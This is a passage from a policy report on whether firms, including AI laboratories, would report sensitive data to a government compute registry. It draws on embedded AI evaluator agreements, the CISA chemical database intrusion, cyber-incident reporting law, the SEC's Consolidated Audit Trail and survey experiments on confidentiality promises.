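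Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI hold back a true statement that Apollo can't otherwise prove. Apollo can at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

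According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the evaluators, supplies their devices and decides whether to grant any further access they request. OpenAI also bans publishing results about internal-only models, which protects plans for future releases. But outsiders know least about those models, so an independent assessment would be especially useful. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

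Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from AI safety researchers. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

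### Evaluators can be hacked too

If records stay inside a company, hackers have no central government file to steal, but evaluators still leave with some confidential information. The evaluator METR (2026) has disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, someone stole a key to publicly available AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits. In May, attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords.

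During the second attack, outsiders could have reached unpublished evaluation data, including some from sensitive models, through a flaw METR had accidentally left open. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers did not discover it and that neither attack exposed sensitive information. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

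METR's most sensitive category of information includes details of training processes and release dates. METR restricts this information to the staff who need it and uses animal codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). Staff also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a series of such answers would reveal which one it does have. These precautions are more specific than anything in the AI laws, but METR is a small nonprofit and still has to defend itself against the hackers who target its clients.

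The agreements give the companies most of the features of a credible security commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI keep much of the data on their own systems, know who is reading it and can remove secrets before publication. An evaluator who finds a problem also can't fine them. So their willingness to open their records to evaluators doesn't show that they would give the same information to a well-protected government register, because an official could use it against them.

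The agreements are also a poor substitute for a register if a government wants to know the country's total computing power. An evaluator could confirm one company's figures without publishing them, but someone would still have to combine the figures from every company. OpenAI's pilots may produce some evidence on how companies respond to requests for information. Transluce plans to publish what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused.

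## Cyber reports to the US government after its own agency was hacked

Hackers have targeted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on cybersecurity, as well as evaluators such as METR. In January 2024, an intruder reached a system in which CISA kept the security plans of chemical plants. CISA was about to propose a rule that would make firms in many industries report cyberattacks to it. Gas and oil associations cited the intrusion in their comments on the rule, but most of industry's objections concerned its scope and workload. Many organisations had already left CISA's voluntary sharing programme, which inspectors blamed mostly on poor recruitment.

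### The break-in at the chemical security database

From 2007 to July 2023, plants that held dangerous chemicals above set amounts had to report to the government under an anti-terrorism programme. They filed through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In a letter to the firms dated 20 June 2024, CISA (2024) listed what the system held:

- surveys of each site's layout, its chemicals and how it stored them
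- assessments of its weak points, such as poor training or a lack of resources
- its security plan, including defences it had not yet built
- personal details of staff and visitors, for checks against the terrorist watch list
- the names and business contact details of the system's users

A saboteur with one plant's file would have known what was there, where it was and which defences were missing. A compute registry could hold the same combination of facts.

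The intruder got in on 23 January through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device that lets users reach an internal network from outside. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against known flaws in the same product. The intruder installed a webshell, a program for running commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. The intrusion lasted until 26 January, when CISA noticed suspicious activity and took the system offline.

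CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. The agency had encrypted the files, and it said the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. It still warned firms that someone might have seen their files without permission. The lack of evidence did not prove that nothing was stolen, and firms had to rely on CISA's own account of what the intruder could reach.

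The firms also had to wait for that account. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA confirmed in March, after Recorded Future News reported the incident, that it had taken two systems offline. CISA's letter to the firms came nearly five months after the intrusion. If the intruder had obtained a plant's security plan, the plant's managers would have wanted to know in January, while they could still change the arrangements the plan described.

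CISA advised firms to maintain their security measures and asked users to change any password they had also used elsewhere. It had never had the authority to collect the addresses of the people whose details firms had submitted for terrorism checks. Collecting less data limited what the intruder could steal, but it also meant that CISA could not contact these people itself. It therefore asked firms either to notify them or to send it their contact details. Firms could decline, and those that helped would receive no compensation.

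A deletion date might have helped more. The chemical programme stopped in July 2023, but its files were still in the system six months later. CISA had some reason to keep them, since Congress might have revived the programme. But many plants probably still had the same layout and much the same defences, so the files remained useful to an attacker.

The programme's end also removed the most direct test of how firms respond to a breach. Chemical companies no longer had to file reports, so nobody could see whether they would have given shorter answers after June 2024.

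### How industry used the intrusion

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required CISA to write the new rule. The rule would require organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA published its proposal in April 2024. Comments closed on 3 July, 13 days after the date of the letter to chemical firms, so many commenters may have written most of their drafts before they learned what the intruder could have seen.

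The American Gas Association (2024) and three other gas and oil associations did cite the intrusion. Some pipeline operators had been part of the chemical programme, so their files may have been in the system. The associations warned that the new reports would make CISA "an attractive target for malicious actors". They also argued that the lack of evidence of copying did not rule out theft by other means, such as screenshots. A screenshot would have been useful only if it showed readable data, which CISA's account of the encryption makes unlikely. But the associations were right that CISA had not proved that the intruder took nothing.

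They also wrote that a narrower rule and a shorter first report would reduce the amount of sensitive data that CISA held, as well as the workload. The trade associations that asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for secure storage a few months later did not link workload to security.

The gas and oil associations wanted the first report to cover only the incident's impact, its timeline and the traces the attacker had left. They objected in particular to describing a firm's defences within 72 hours, because the description would take too long to write. It would also be one of the most useful parts of the report to another attacker, so dropping it would have helped the associations whether they cared more about the risk or the work. The security of the reported information is the last of the six requests in their summary.

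EDUCAUSE (2024), an association for information technology in higher education, and its co-signers were also worried about the security of the reports, because they expected CISA to collect highly sensitive information it did not need. They also wanted to know how CISA would stop impostors from filing false reports in an organisation's name. A false report could waste officials' time or damage the named organisation even if nobody stole anything from CISA.

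SIFMA (2024), which represents securities firms, and three banking associations opened their letter with four main recommendations, which covered which incidents to report, what to include, when to send updates and which records to keep. None concerned the security of CISA's systems. Vasquez (2024), who reviewed the comments for a news article, found that industry wanted the rule scaled back.

CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It let firms comment again in 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes a series of public meetings in June. CISA sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on 10 November. According to the agency, many of the comments had asked for a narrower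 scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules.

The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) lists issues that companies could still raise with the White House: overlapping rules, scope, deadlines, record-keeping and cost. The list does not include the security of CISA's own systems. The intrusion seems to have had little lasting effect on what industry asks for more than two years later. CISA may have strengthened its storage plans anyway, but the government has not released the text of the final rule.

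### What the law promises firms that report

CIRCIA already gives firms most of the protections they usually ask for. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and courts can't admit them as evidence against the firm. Regulators generally may not take action against a firm using information they obtained only through its report. These protections address lawful disclosure and, to some extent, government use.

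The Act also sets a minimum standard for storage, which section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not. CISA must protect the reports at least as well as a "moderate impact" federal system. This is the middle of three levels and covers systems where a breach would do serious harm, while the highest covers severe or catastrophic harm. One report on a contained attack probably belongs in the middle level, but a collection of reports describing weaknesses at power companies and hospitals might belong in the highest.

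A firm that stays silent has less protection than one that reports. If CISA believes that a firm has failed to report, it can ask for the information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass what it learns through the subpoena to regulators or prosecutors if the facts could justify enforcement. A firm that fears that the government will use its information against it therefore has a reason to file promptly. A compute registry could use the same arrangement.

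Until the final rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily and ask for protection under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which Congress created in 2002. The programme covers information about critical infrastructure security that is not normally public. If CISA accepts a submission, federal, state and local agencies can't release it in response to a public-records request or use it to regulate the organisation. Nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the organisation's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

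The programme protects only voluntary submissions, so it would not cover the compulsory fields of a compute registry. It might cover extra details a firm volunteered, such as a description of an attempted break-in at a data centre. Like section 705, it does not prevent hacking.

### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower kind of exchange, the sharing of cyber threat "indicators". These are technical details such as the address of a hostile server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the government or one another under its rules. An indicator can help other organisations block the same attacker, and it usually reveals much less about the sender than a full incident report.

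The law expired at the end of September 2025. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, Congress renewed it on 12 November through 30 January 2026. Congress has since passed short extensions, with lapses in between. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal of the information sharing law only if Congress also restricts how the government can press social media companies over users' posts. The dispute therefore has little to do with companies' secrets. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew the law for ten years. They argued that AI had shortened the time between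 the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, and that fast sharing depended on legal certainty.

The lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection affects sharing. If firms shared mainly because of the protection, sharing should have fallen when it disappeared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange cyber threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or those already sharing from doing more.

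This is one person's impression, and his members had already chosen to share. The first lapse also lasted only about six weeks, and a bill introduced at the time would have restored the protections retroactively. Firms may have kept their systems running because they expected Congress to act, so a permanent expiry could have a larger effect. CISA officials expected the number of shared indicators to fall if the law ended.

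Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, for example to cover "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. An AI laboratory that reported such an attack would help other developers recognise the pattern, but might also have to reveal how it detected the copying.

### Why participation in automated sharing fell

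In 2016, CISA launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme in which participants' computers exchange cyber threat indicators with CISA's in real time. CISA removes the sender's identity before passing an indicator on. The non-federal participants include state governments and foreign partners as well as companies. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

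| Year | Federal participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million | Participation peaks |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million | |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million | New version in March; CISA pauses outreach in May; a large federal contributor stops |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million | CISA shuts down the old version in May |
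| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million | Intrusion in January; a large private contributor joins in March |

The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* describes the inspector general's earlier report, from 2024. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation discovered the programme only through its own research. The inspectors repeatedly tried and failed to interview CISA's senior managers about the plans they had dropped.

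Poor outreach is a plausible reason for slow recruitment, but the pause can't explain the largest loss, because about half of the participants left between 2020 and 2021, before it began. CISA may also have lost some participants in 2023 because it shut down the old version of the software and they had not switched to the new one.

One reason for the fall in shared indicators was distrust of the system's security, but that distrust came from a federal agency. The agency, which the inspector general did not name, stopped sharing in 2022 because of "unspecified security concerns" about transferring information from its own system. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the collection reserved for federal agencies shrank from about 9.48 million indicators in 2021 to 0.41 million in 2022. Nearly all of the fall was in this collection. Subtracting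 its figures from the totals leaves about 404,000 indicators in the other collections in 2021 and 396,000 in 2022, a fall of 2 percent.

As far as is known, neither of the inspector general's reports named distrust of CISA's security as a reason companies left. CISA officials told the inspectors about other obstacles: many commercial security products did not fully support the programme's data format, and participants had trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their own industry. A company that receives thousands of irrelevant warnings has little reason to stay connected, however well CISA protects its data.

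The new version of March 2022 let participants submit indicators anonymously, but the number of non-federal participants still fell from 117 that year to 71 in 2023. The 2015 law was in force both while participation rose and while it fell, so it can't explain the change.

The chemical intrusion does not seem to have frightened companies away. In 2024, the number of non-federal participants rose to 87 and the number of shared indicators grew almost tenfold. But one cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million, still nearly 40 percent more than in 2023. These totals probably count many indicators twice, because the same indicator can appear in more than one collection.

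The increase suggests that one breach did not stop organisations from sharing fairly harmless data. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond if asked to describe their defences on a form. The reporting-decision model predicts that firms will withhold sensitive answers first, and an anonymous list of hostile servers is not very sensitive.

Asking organisations directly would be better, but when the inspector general contacted 135 participants, only ten replied, all of them private. The ten found the programme useful, but organisations that disliked or distrusted it were probably less likely to respond. The programme had only 105 participants in 2024, so the list of 135 may have included some that had already left, and their reasons for leaving would have been the most informative.

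The banking associations' comments on CIRCIA describe the opposite problem, that firms report too much. Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose cyberattacks that are material to investors. According to SIFMA and its co-signers, companies have consistently disclosed attacks well below that threshold because they fear that the authorities will second-guess them. The associations had a reason to stress this, because they wanted a higher threshold for CISA's rule, but an SEC official also had to tell companies in May 2024 to disclose less serious attacks in a different way. These companies disclosed their attacks publicly because they were more afraid of the penalty for silence than of publicity.

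## The US database of every stock trade

For years, US brokers warned that hackers would attack the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central record of orders and trades in US stocks and options. Unlike CISA's sharing programme, which is voluntary, the CAT is mandatory for brokers that handle orders. Brokers have made few reporting errors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has gradually dropped the customer data they most feared losing. A broker would find it hard to leave out an order because the other firms that handle it send in their own records.

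### From the crash of 2010 to a single record

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took until the end of September to publish a full account. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records available to them at the time. Investigators could send brokers electronic requests called "blue sheets", and orders in different markets were recorded separately. Combining these records was slow and prone to error, partly because they did not always share an identifier for the same order.

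The SEC proposed a single record on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted the requirement in 2012 as Rule 613. The exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the database was complete. Brokers and exchanges report each time they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The exchanges share responsibility for the database with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers under the SEC's oversight, and a company called FINRA CAT runs it. In 2024 the database took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times the number in the original plan.

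That plan also called for a file on every customer, with their name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and account numbers. An investigator or a thief could have used it to find everything one person had traded through several brokers.

### One target for hackers

*The Consolidated Audit Trail and Customer PII*, by the securities industry association SIFMA, cites the theft of federal employees' records from the Office of Personnel Management and a 2016 hack of EDGAR, the SEC's own system for company filings. These are good examples of government breaches, and much more specific than most of the trade associations' 2024 comments on AI reporting.

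WatersTechnology's *SEC attorney defends personal information in the Cat* reports that brokers and exchanges also disagreed about who should pay after a breach. The exchanges asked the SEC to let them cap their liability to brokers, and the SEC refused in October 2021. A cap would have made the exchanges' security promise less credible, because a breach would have cost them less.

The number of authorised users was another concern. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that the database must be able to serve at least 3,000 people at once. It also reports that an SEC employee opened confidential enforcement files at home and let her adult son see them, and that he posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. The files were in a different SEC system, so the case is decent evidence about the SEC's staff but not about the database's defences. The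 American Securities Association (ASA), which represents brokers and financial advisers, still used it to argue against the CAT.

Civil-liberties objections concern what the government itself might do with the records. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, represents investors in a Texas lawsuit that challenges the SEC's authority to create the database. The ASA has argued that collecting investors' personal data without a warrant violates their constitutional right to privacy. The SEC has asked the public how to stop officials from using the database to monitor people out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

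### What the objectors won

The SEC removed the personal data in three steps.

| Date | What the SEC removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers | Names, addresses, years of birth |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and years of birth of US individuals | The same details for foreigners and companies, and older data on US individuals |
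| January 2026 | The remaining names and addresses, employer identification numbers and the older data | A coded identifier for each customer |

Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman in 2020, said the first change left only "phone book" information. The ASA sued anyway, according to InvestmentNews' *Trade group sues SEC to stop collection of retail investor data*. Its fear could still have been sincere. A phone book doesn't list what people own, and a burglar or fraudster would find a name and address much more useful alongside a record of large trades.

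FINRA, which operates the database, eventually took the brokers' side. In January 2025, its president, Robert Cook, asked the SEC to stop collecting ordinary investors' personal data. The SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, granted most of this within a month. FTF News' *The SEC is exempting personal data from the CAT process* reports that he considered the details unnecessary and thought they might tempt hackers. Politics probably mattered too. All three removals came under chairmen chosen by President Trump, whereas in 2021, under an acting chair chosen by President Biden, an SEC adviser publicly defended collecting the data.

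Removing the data has taken longer than deciding to remove it. According to the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) for June, the system would ignore names, addresses and years of birth from late July, and is due to reject any file that contains them from 7 December 2026.

Brokers still convert each Social Security number into a code, which the CAT uses to generate the customer's identifier. The same person therefore gets the same identifier at every broker. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a thief who had the codes and knew the conversion method could recover the Social Security numbers by trying every value. The ASA wants the SEC to abandon the identifier and rely on each broker's own account numbers. Investigators would then have more trouble spotting someone who manipulated a share price through accounts at several firms.

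Objectors had less success with proposals to protect the data that stayed in the database. In August 2020, the SEC proposed that exchange staff do most of their analysis inside secure workspaces and download much less. SIFMA complained in *A Safer CAT for Investors* that the SEC had still not adopted the proposal when the database was nearly finished and regulators were already using the trading records. In its 2026 concept release, the SEC again asked whether everyone with access should follow the same security rules. The existing plan requires encryption, multi-factor authentication and logs of who does what, but lets each exchange set its own policies as long as they are "comparable" to the central ones.

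SIFMA had also suggested that brokers keep customers' identities and supply them when a regulator asked about a suspicious trade. Regulators now get names in much the same way, through requests to brokers known as blue sheets, because the CAT no longer holds them. But one commenter told the SEC that a single blue sheet reply could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. Removing data from the CAT has therefore made it a less attractive target but has not eliminated the risk.

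### Disputes over cost and legal authority

The CAT's annual budget reached $248 million in 2025, compared with the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $55.8 million. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the CAT's funding model, which allowed exchanges to pass their share of the cost on to brokers. The court ruled mainly that the SEC had not justified this pass-through, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, and its decision did not concern hacking. The SEC has since approved a temporary model that divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. A group including the ASA challenged that model in March 2026.

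The Texas case about the SEC's authority has produced no comparable ruling. In February 2026, the judge agreed to keep the case on hold until 15 July while the SEC reviewed the database. No court ordered any of the removals of personal data.

In March 2026, the SEC let the exchanges delete data more than three years old. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) lists this change among several measures to save money. If the exchanges delete the older data, a breach will also expose fewer years of trading.

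On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers would keep filing substantially the same information, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). The ASA, which had called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the proposal even though the SEC would still hold the trading records. SIFMA also supports the change, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

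Fear of a breach alone does not easily explain this, since SIFMA had cited the hack of EDGAR as a reason to distrust government databases. Brokers may have less to fear now that most personal data is gone. They would also stop paying for the system. Cboe, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel also supported public funding, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

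### How matching exposes an omission

Suppose an investor places an order with Broker A, which passes it to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. Broker A reports that it sent the order and includes an identifier. Broker B reports receiving an order from A with the same identifier, then reports sending it to the exchange. The exchange reports receiving it from B. FINRA CAT links these records into one chain, from the customer's instruction to the final trade.

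If Broker A leaves out its report, B's record of receiving the order has no match, and the gap shows up the next day and points to A. To hide the order, A would have to persuade B to leave it out too, and B would then have to explain the exchange's record of it. This works even if A doesn't trust the database, as long as A expects B to report.

Matching cannot catch every error. If a customer places an order and cancels it before the broker sends it anywhere, no other firm has a record of it. Brokers also sometimes combine several customers' orders into one. Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that brokers do not have to provide some of the links between these orders until January 2028. And a match shows only that two firms' records agree, when both may have copied a false figure from the same source.

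### What the error rates show

In June 2026, the error rate was 0.18 percent for brokers' stock records, down from 0.46 percent in March, and 0.20 percent for their options records, up from 0.14 percent. Only authorised users can see the detailed report cards on individual brokers, so outsiders can't tell whether a few firms cause most of the errors.

The monthly rates count late reports as errors. The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2025) for December gives daily figures that separate late reports from other errors. From 14 November to 11 December 2025, the CAT processed about 1.3 trillion stock records from brokers and counted 37.8 billion errors, or 2.9 percent. Late reports made up 99.7 percent of those errors. The other errors came to about one record in 14,000.

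20 and 21 November account for 87 percent of the errors. The figures for 21 November are uncertain, because the counts imply that 17.5 percent of records were late, while another table in the same presentation gives 2.4 percent. Either way, the pattern looks like a technical failure at one or more large firms. A broker trying to hide its trades would gain nothing by reporting them a few days late.

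On 20 November, 8.6 percent of the reports of stock orders received from another firm initially had no matching record from the sender. By the fifth trading day afterwards, the share had fallen to 0.01 percent, presumably because the missing reports had arrived. The corrected share never exceeded 0.22 percent on any day in the whole period, for stocks or options, so brokers were leaving out very few of the orders they sent to one another.

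The results were worse for options in a category labelled "trade". In the second half of November, between 0.9 and 2.1 percent of records in this category were still wrong after five days, but the rate was below 0.7 percent on every day in early December. The category is so small that it barely affects the overall rate.

### Whether fear changed the returns

These figures fit the idea that when omissions are easy to detect, firms that fear a breach keep filing while they try to change the rule. In the reporting-decision model, too, a firm that is certain to be caught reports if the penalty is large enough, even without better security. Lobbying is also cheap. According to Legis1, the ASA reported $160,000 of lobbying in the second and third quarters of 2026 in filings that named CAT issues.

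Detecting omissions does little if nobody punishes them, as happened with the chipmakers in 2021. FINRA and the exchanges are required to enforce the reporting rules against their members, and a broker needs to stay on good terms with them to remain in business. FINRA and the exchanges also know which brokers should be filing, unlike the European officials who received so few reports from data centres.

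Other explanations fit the data too. Brokers' computers produce these reports automatically, so leaving out selected orders would take extra work. Much of the sensitive information also belongs to customers, who would suffer most of the direct harm from a leak. An AI laboratory reporting its own training plans has more to lose than a broker does. Brokers do have their own secrets, such as trading strategies that a rival could infer from their orders, but their public objections have mostly been about investors' personal data.

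A better test would compare gaps in the customer file with gaps in the trading records. No exchange can confirm a customer's address or year of birth, so a broker that feared a breach could have left those fields blank with less risk than omitting a trade. If those fields had many more gaps than the trading records, and the gaps shrank when security improved, that would be good evidence that matching had kept the trading records complete. But the published error rates cover only orders and trades, and the SEC has now removed most of the customer fields needed for the comparison.

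### Matching the records of computing clusters

Nobody has built a system like this for computing clusters, although many of the necessary records exist. The table shows what an agency could compare.

| What a firm reports | Who else has a record | What the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips it owns | The seller | Resold or smuggled chips, and chips a firm designs for its own use |
| Electricity a site uses | The utility | Power generated on site, and how much of the total goes to AI |
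| Computing power it rents | The cloud provider | Training on a firm's own cluster |
| Planned training runs | Usually nobody | Nearly everything |
| Cyber protections | Usually nobody outside the firm and its contractors | Nearly everything |

A compute registry would hold far fewer records, but they would match less exactly. Two brokers describe the same order within a day and use the same identifier, whereas a chip lasts for years, and its owner may move it, sell it or keep it as a spare. If a seller reports delivering 20,000 chips and the buyer lists 15,000, the missing 5,000 may be in a warehouse or in another country, and an official would have to ask where they are.

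Firms that design their own chips and run them in their own data centres are harder still to check. Google does this with many of its AI chips, so for much of its computing power there is no independent buyer or landlord for an agency to ask. The agency could ask the factory that made the chips, but the factory may be abroad and outside its authority. The SEC doesn't have this problem with US exchanges because it regulates them directly.

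The CAT's most useful lesson for a compute registry may be that matching records takes little sensitive data. FINRA CAT links orders by their identifiers, so it can still match them after the SEC has removed every customer's name. An agency could similarly compare chip serial numbers and quantities without knowing what a laboratory was training. It could then check a firm's capacity while keeping the firm's most valuable secrets out of the register. To get truthful answers about next year's training runs or a site's defences, the agency would still have to send inspectors or earn the firm's trust.

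## Experiments on whether confidentiality promises raise response

An agency has no outside record of a laboratory's training plans, so it may try to get fuller answers by promising to keep those answers secret. Survey researchers have tested such promises since at least the 1970s, usually by giving randomly chosen groups different wordings and comparing how many people answer. Stronger promises have helped slightly on sensitive questions, but the wording has made little difference on ordinary ones. Most people in these experiments were free not to answer, so the results are only a rough guide to how a large AI company would treat a compulsory form.

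### Sensitive and ordinary questions

Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995), in *Confidentiality assurances and response*, combined the results of earlier experiments to test whether a stronger assurance of confidentiality improves response. They found no evidence that it does in general, but it did help when researchers asked for sensitive data. This effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained after they controlled for other differences between the experiments.

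This fits the reporting-decision model, in which confidentiality makes little difference to answers that would do no harm if leaked. In a compute registry, a confidentiality promise should therefore raise response more for questions about planned training than for questions about a site's address.

Exceptions can weaken a confidentiality promise. *2010 Census Confidentiality Notification Experiment Report* (Hill, Rothhaas and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1978 study by Eleanor Singer in which an absolute assurance led people to leave fewer sensitive questions blank. When the assurance included the phrase "except as required by law", people answered fewer questions. Most real promises to firms need a similar exception, such as the one for national defence in section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

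### Do elaborate promises raise suspicion?

Some studies from the 1980s and early 1990s found that long, detailed assurances could backfire when the questions were harmless. Hill and colleagues suggest that people may have wondered whether their answers could fall into the wrong hands. For example, a promise to protect answers under threat of prison could make someone asked about their favourite television programme suspect that the survey had another purpose.

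Later census experiments mostly did not reproduce this result. In 2000, the Census Bureau told some households that it might link their answers to other government records. A general statement slightly reduced the number of forms people mailed back, but a more specific one did not. If more detail made people more suspicious, the specific statement should have had the larger effect.

The Bureau ran another experiment during the 2010 census, with 54,386 addresses. One group got the ordinary letter, and two others got letters that also said, on the back, that other agencies might supply information about the household and that the law would protect it. In both of those groups 78.9 percent of occupied households returned the form, compared with 78.2 percent in the first. The difference was not statistically significant, and given the size of the experiment, the added text very probably did not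 lower the return rate by even one percentage point. The groups differed slightly in how many people skipped particular questions, but the researchers could not explain why.

Legal compulsion has had a clearer effect than confidentiality promises. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent census questionnaires to 30,000 households with one of two confidentiality assurances, and the choice of assurance made no significant difference. Telling people that the law required them to answer raised completion, even when the message appeared only on the envelope.

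### The chance of a leak and the harm it would do

*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, by Couper, Singer and colleagues, came closer to how a firm might think about a register. In 2008 the researchers mailed questionnaires on sex, money, work or leisure to a national sample of 8,000 people. Some cover letters gave a one in ten chance that someone would connect the recipient's name with the answers, and others gave a one in a million chance. Half of these letters also listed what might happen next, such as a partner discovering an affair. The table shows the share of people who returned the questionnaire.

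| Stated chance of a leak | Letter lists the possible harm | Letter does not |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| One in a million | 28.7% | 29.9% |

Among people whose letters mentioned neither risk nor harm, 28.6 percent replied. Couper and colleagues conclude that the harm affected participation and the stated risk did not. That is right on average, but the effect of the stated risk differed depending on whether the letter listed the harm. When it did, the higher risk lowered returns by 4.7 percentage points, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1 percent of the time. When it did not, returns were slightly higher at the higher risk, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

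So people may consider the probability of a leak once they have a definite loss in mind. This comparison needs repeating, because its two conditions were selected after the fact from a larger experiment. But a company's lawyers will have thought about the losses before they open the form, so they may care about the probability more than the average recipient of these letters did.

The questionnaire's topic affected response more than anything in the letter. About 20 percent of people returned the questionnaires on sex and money, compared with 37 percent for work and leisure. Those who returned a questionnaire on a sensitive topic also left more questions blank, and the wording of the letter had no effect on this. That is discouraging for a compulsory register, where firms have to file something and the agency mainly hopes for fewer blanks.

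### The cybersecurity sentence of 2015

In December 2015, Congress required civilian agencies to let the Department of Homeland Security scan their internet traffic for attacks, using a system called EINSTEIN. The scanning made a breach less likely, but it weakened the statistical agencies' promise that only their own staff and sworn agents would see people's answers. The agencies had to tell respondents about the change without frightening them.

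The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tested adding a sentence to the end of its confidentiality pledge, stating that federal systems "are protected from malicious activities through cybersecurity screening of transmitted data". *Multi-mode question pretesting* (Kaplan and Edgar, 2020) reports interviews with 23 former BLS respondents and two online experiments. The Census Bureau tested two sentences, one of which named the Department of Homeland Security. *Do They Read It?* (Eggleston, Olmsted Hawala and Edgar, 2017) describes how the Census Bureau tracked volunteers' eyes as they read. *In an Era of Enhanced Cybersecurity* (2022) reports the largest test, which was part of a real survey of school principals.

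| Test | What varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Ordinary pledge, or one of two sentences on monitoring | 30 volunteers | People read the pledge but paid no particular attention to the new sentence |
| First online test | Pledge with or without the BLS sentence | 1,128, of whom 76.6% finished | No difference in completion or blanks |
| Second online test | The same, with a second survey a week later | 610, of whom 76.0% returned | No difference in returns; fewer answers on household income with the sentence |
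| Survey of principals | DHS named, "Federal employees and contractors", or only a legal citation; with or without the penalties for leaks | 4,122 principals | No significant differences in response |

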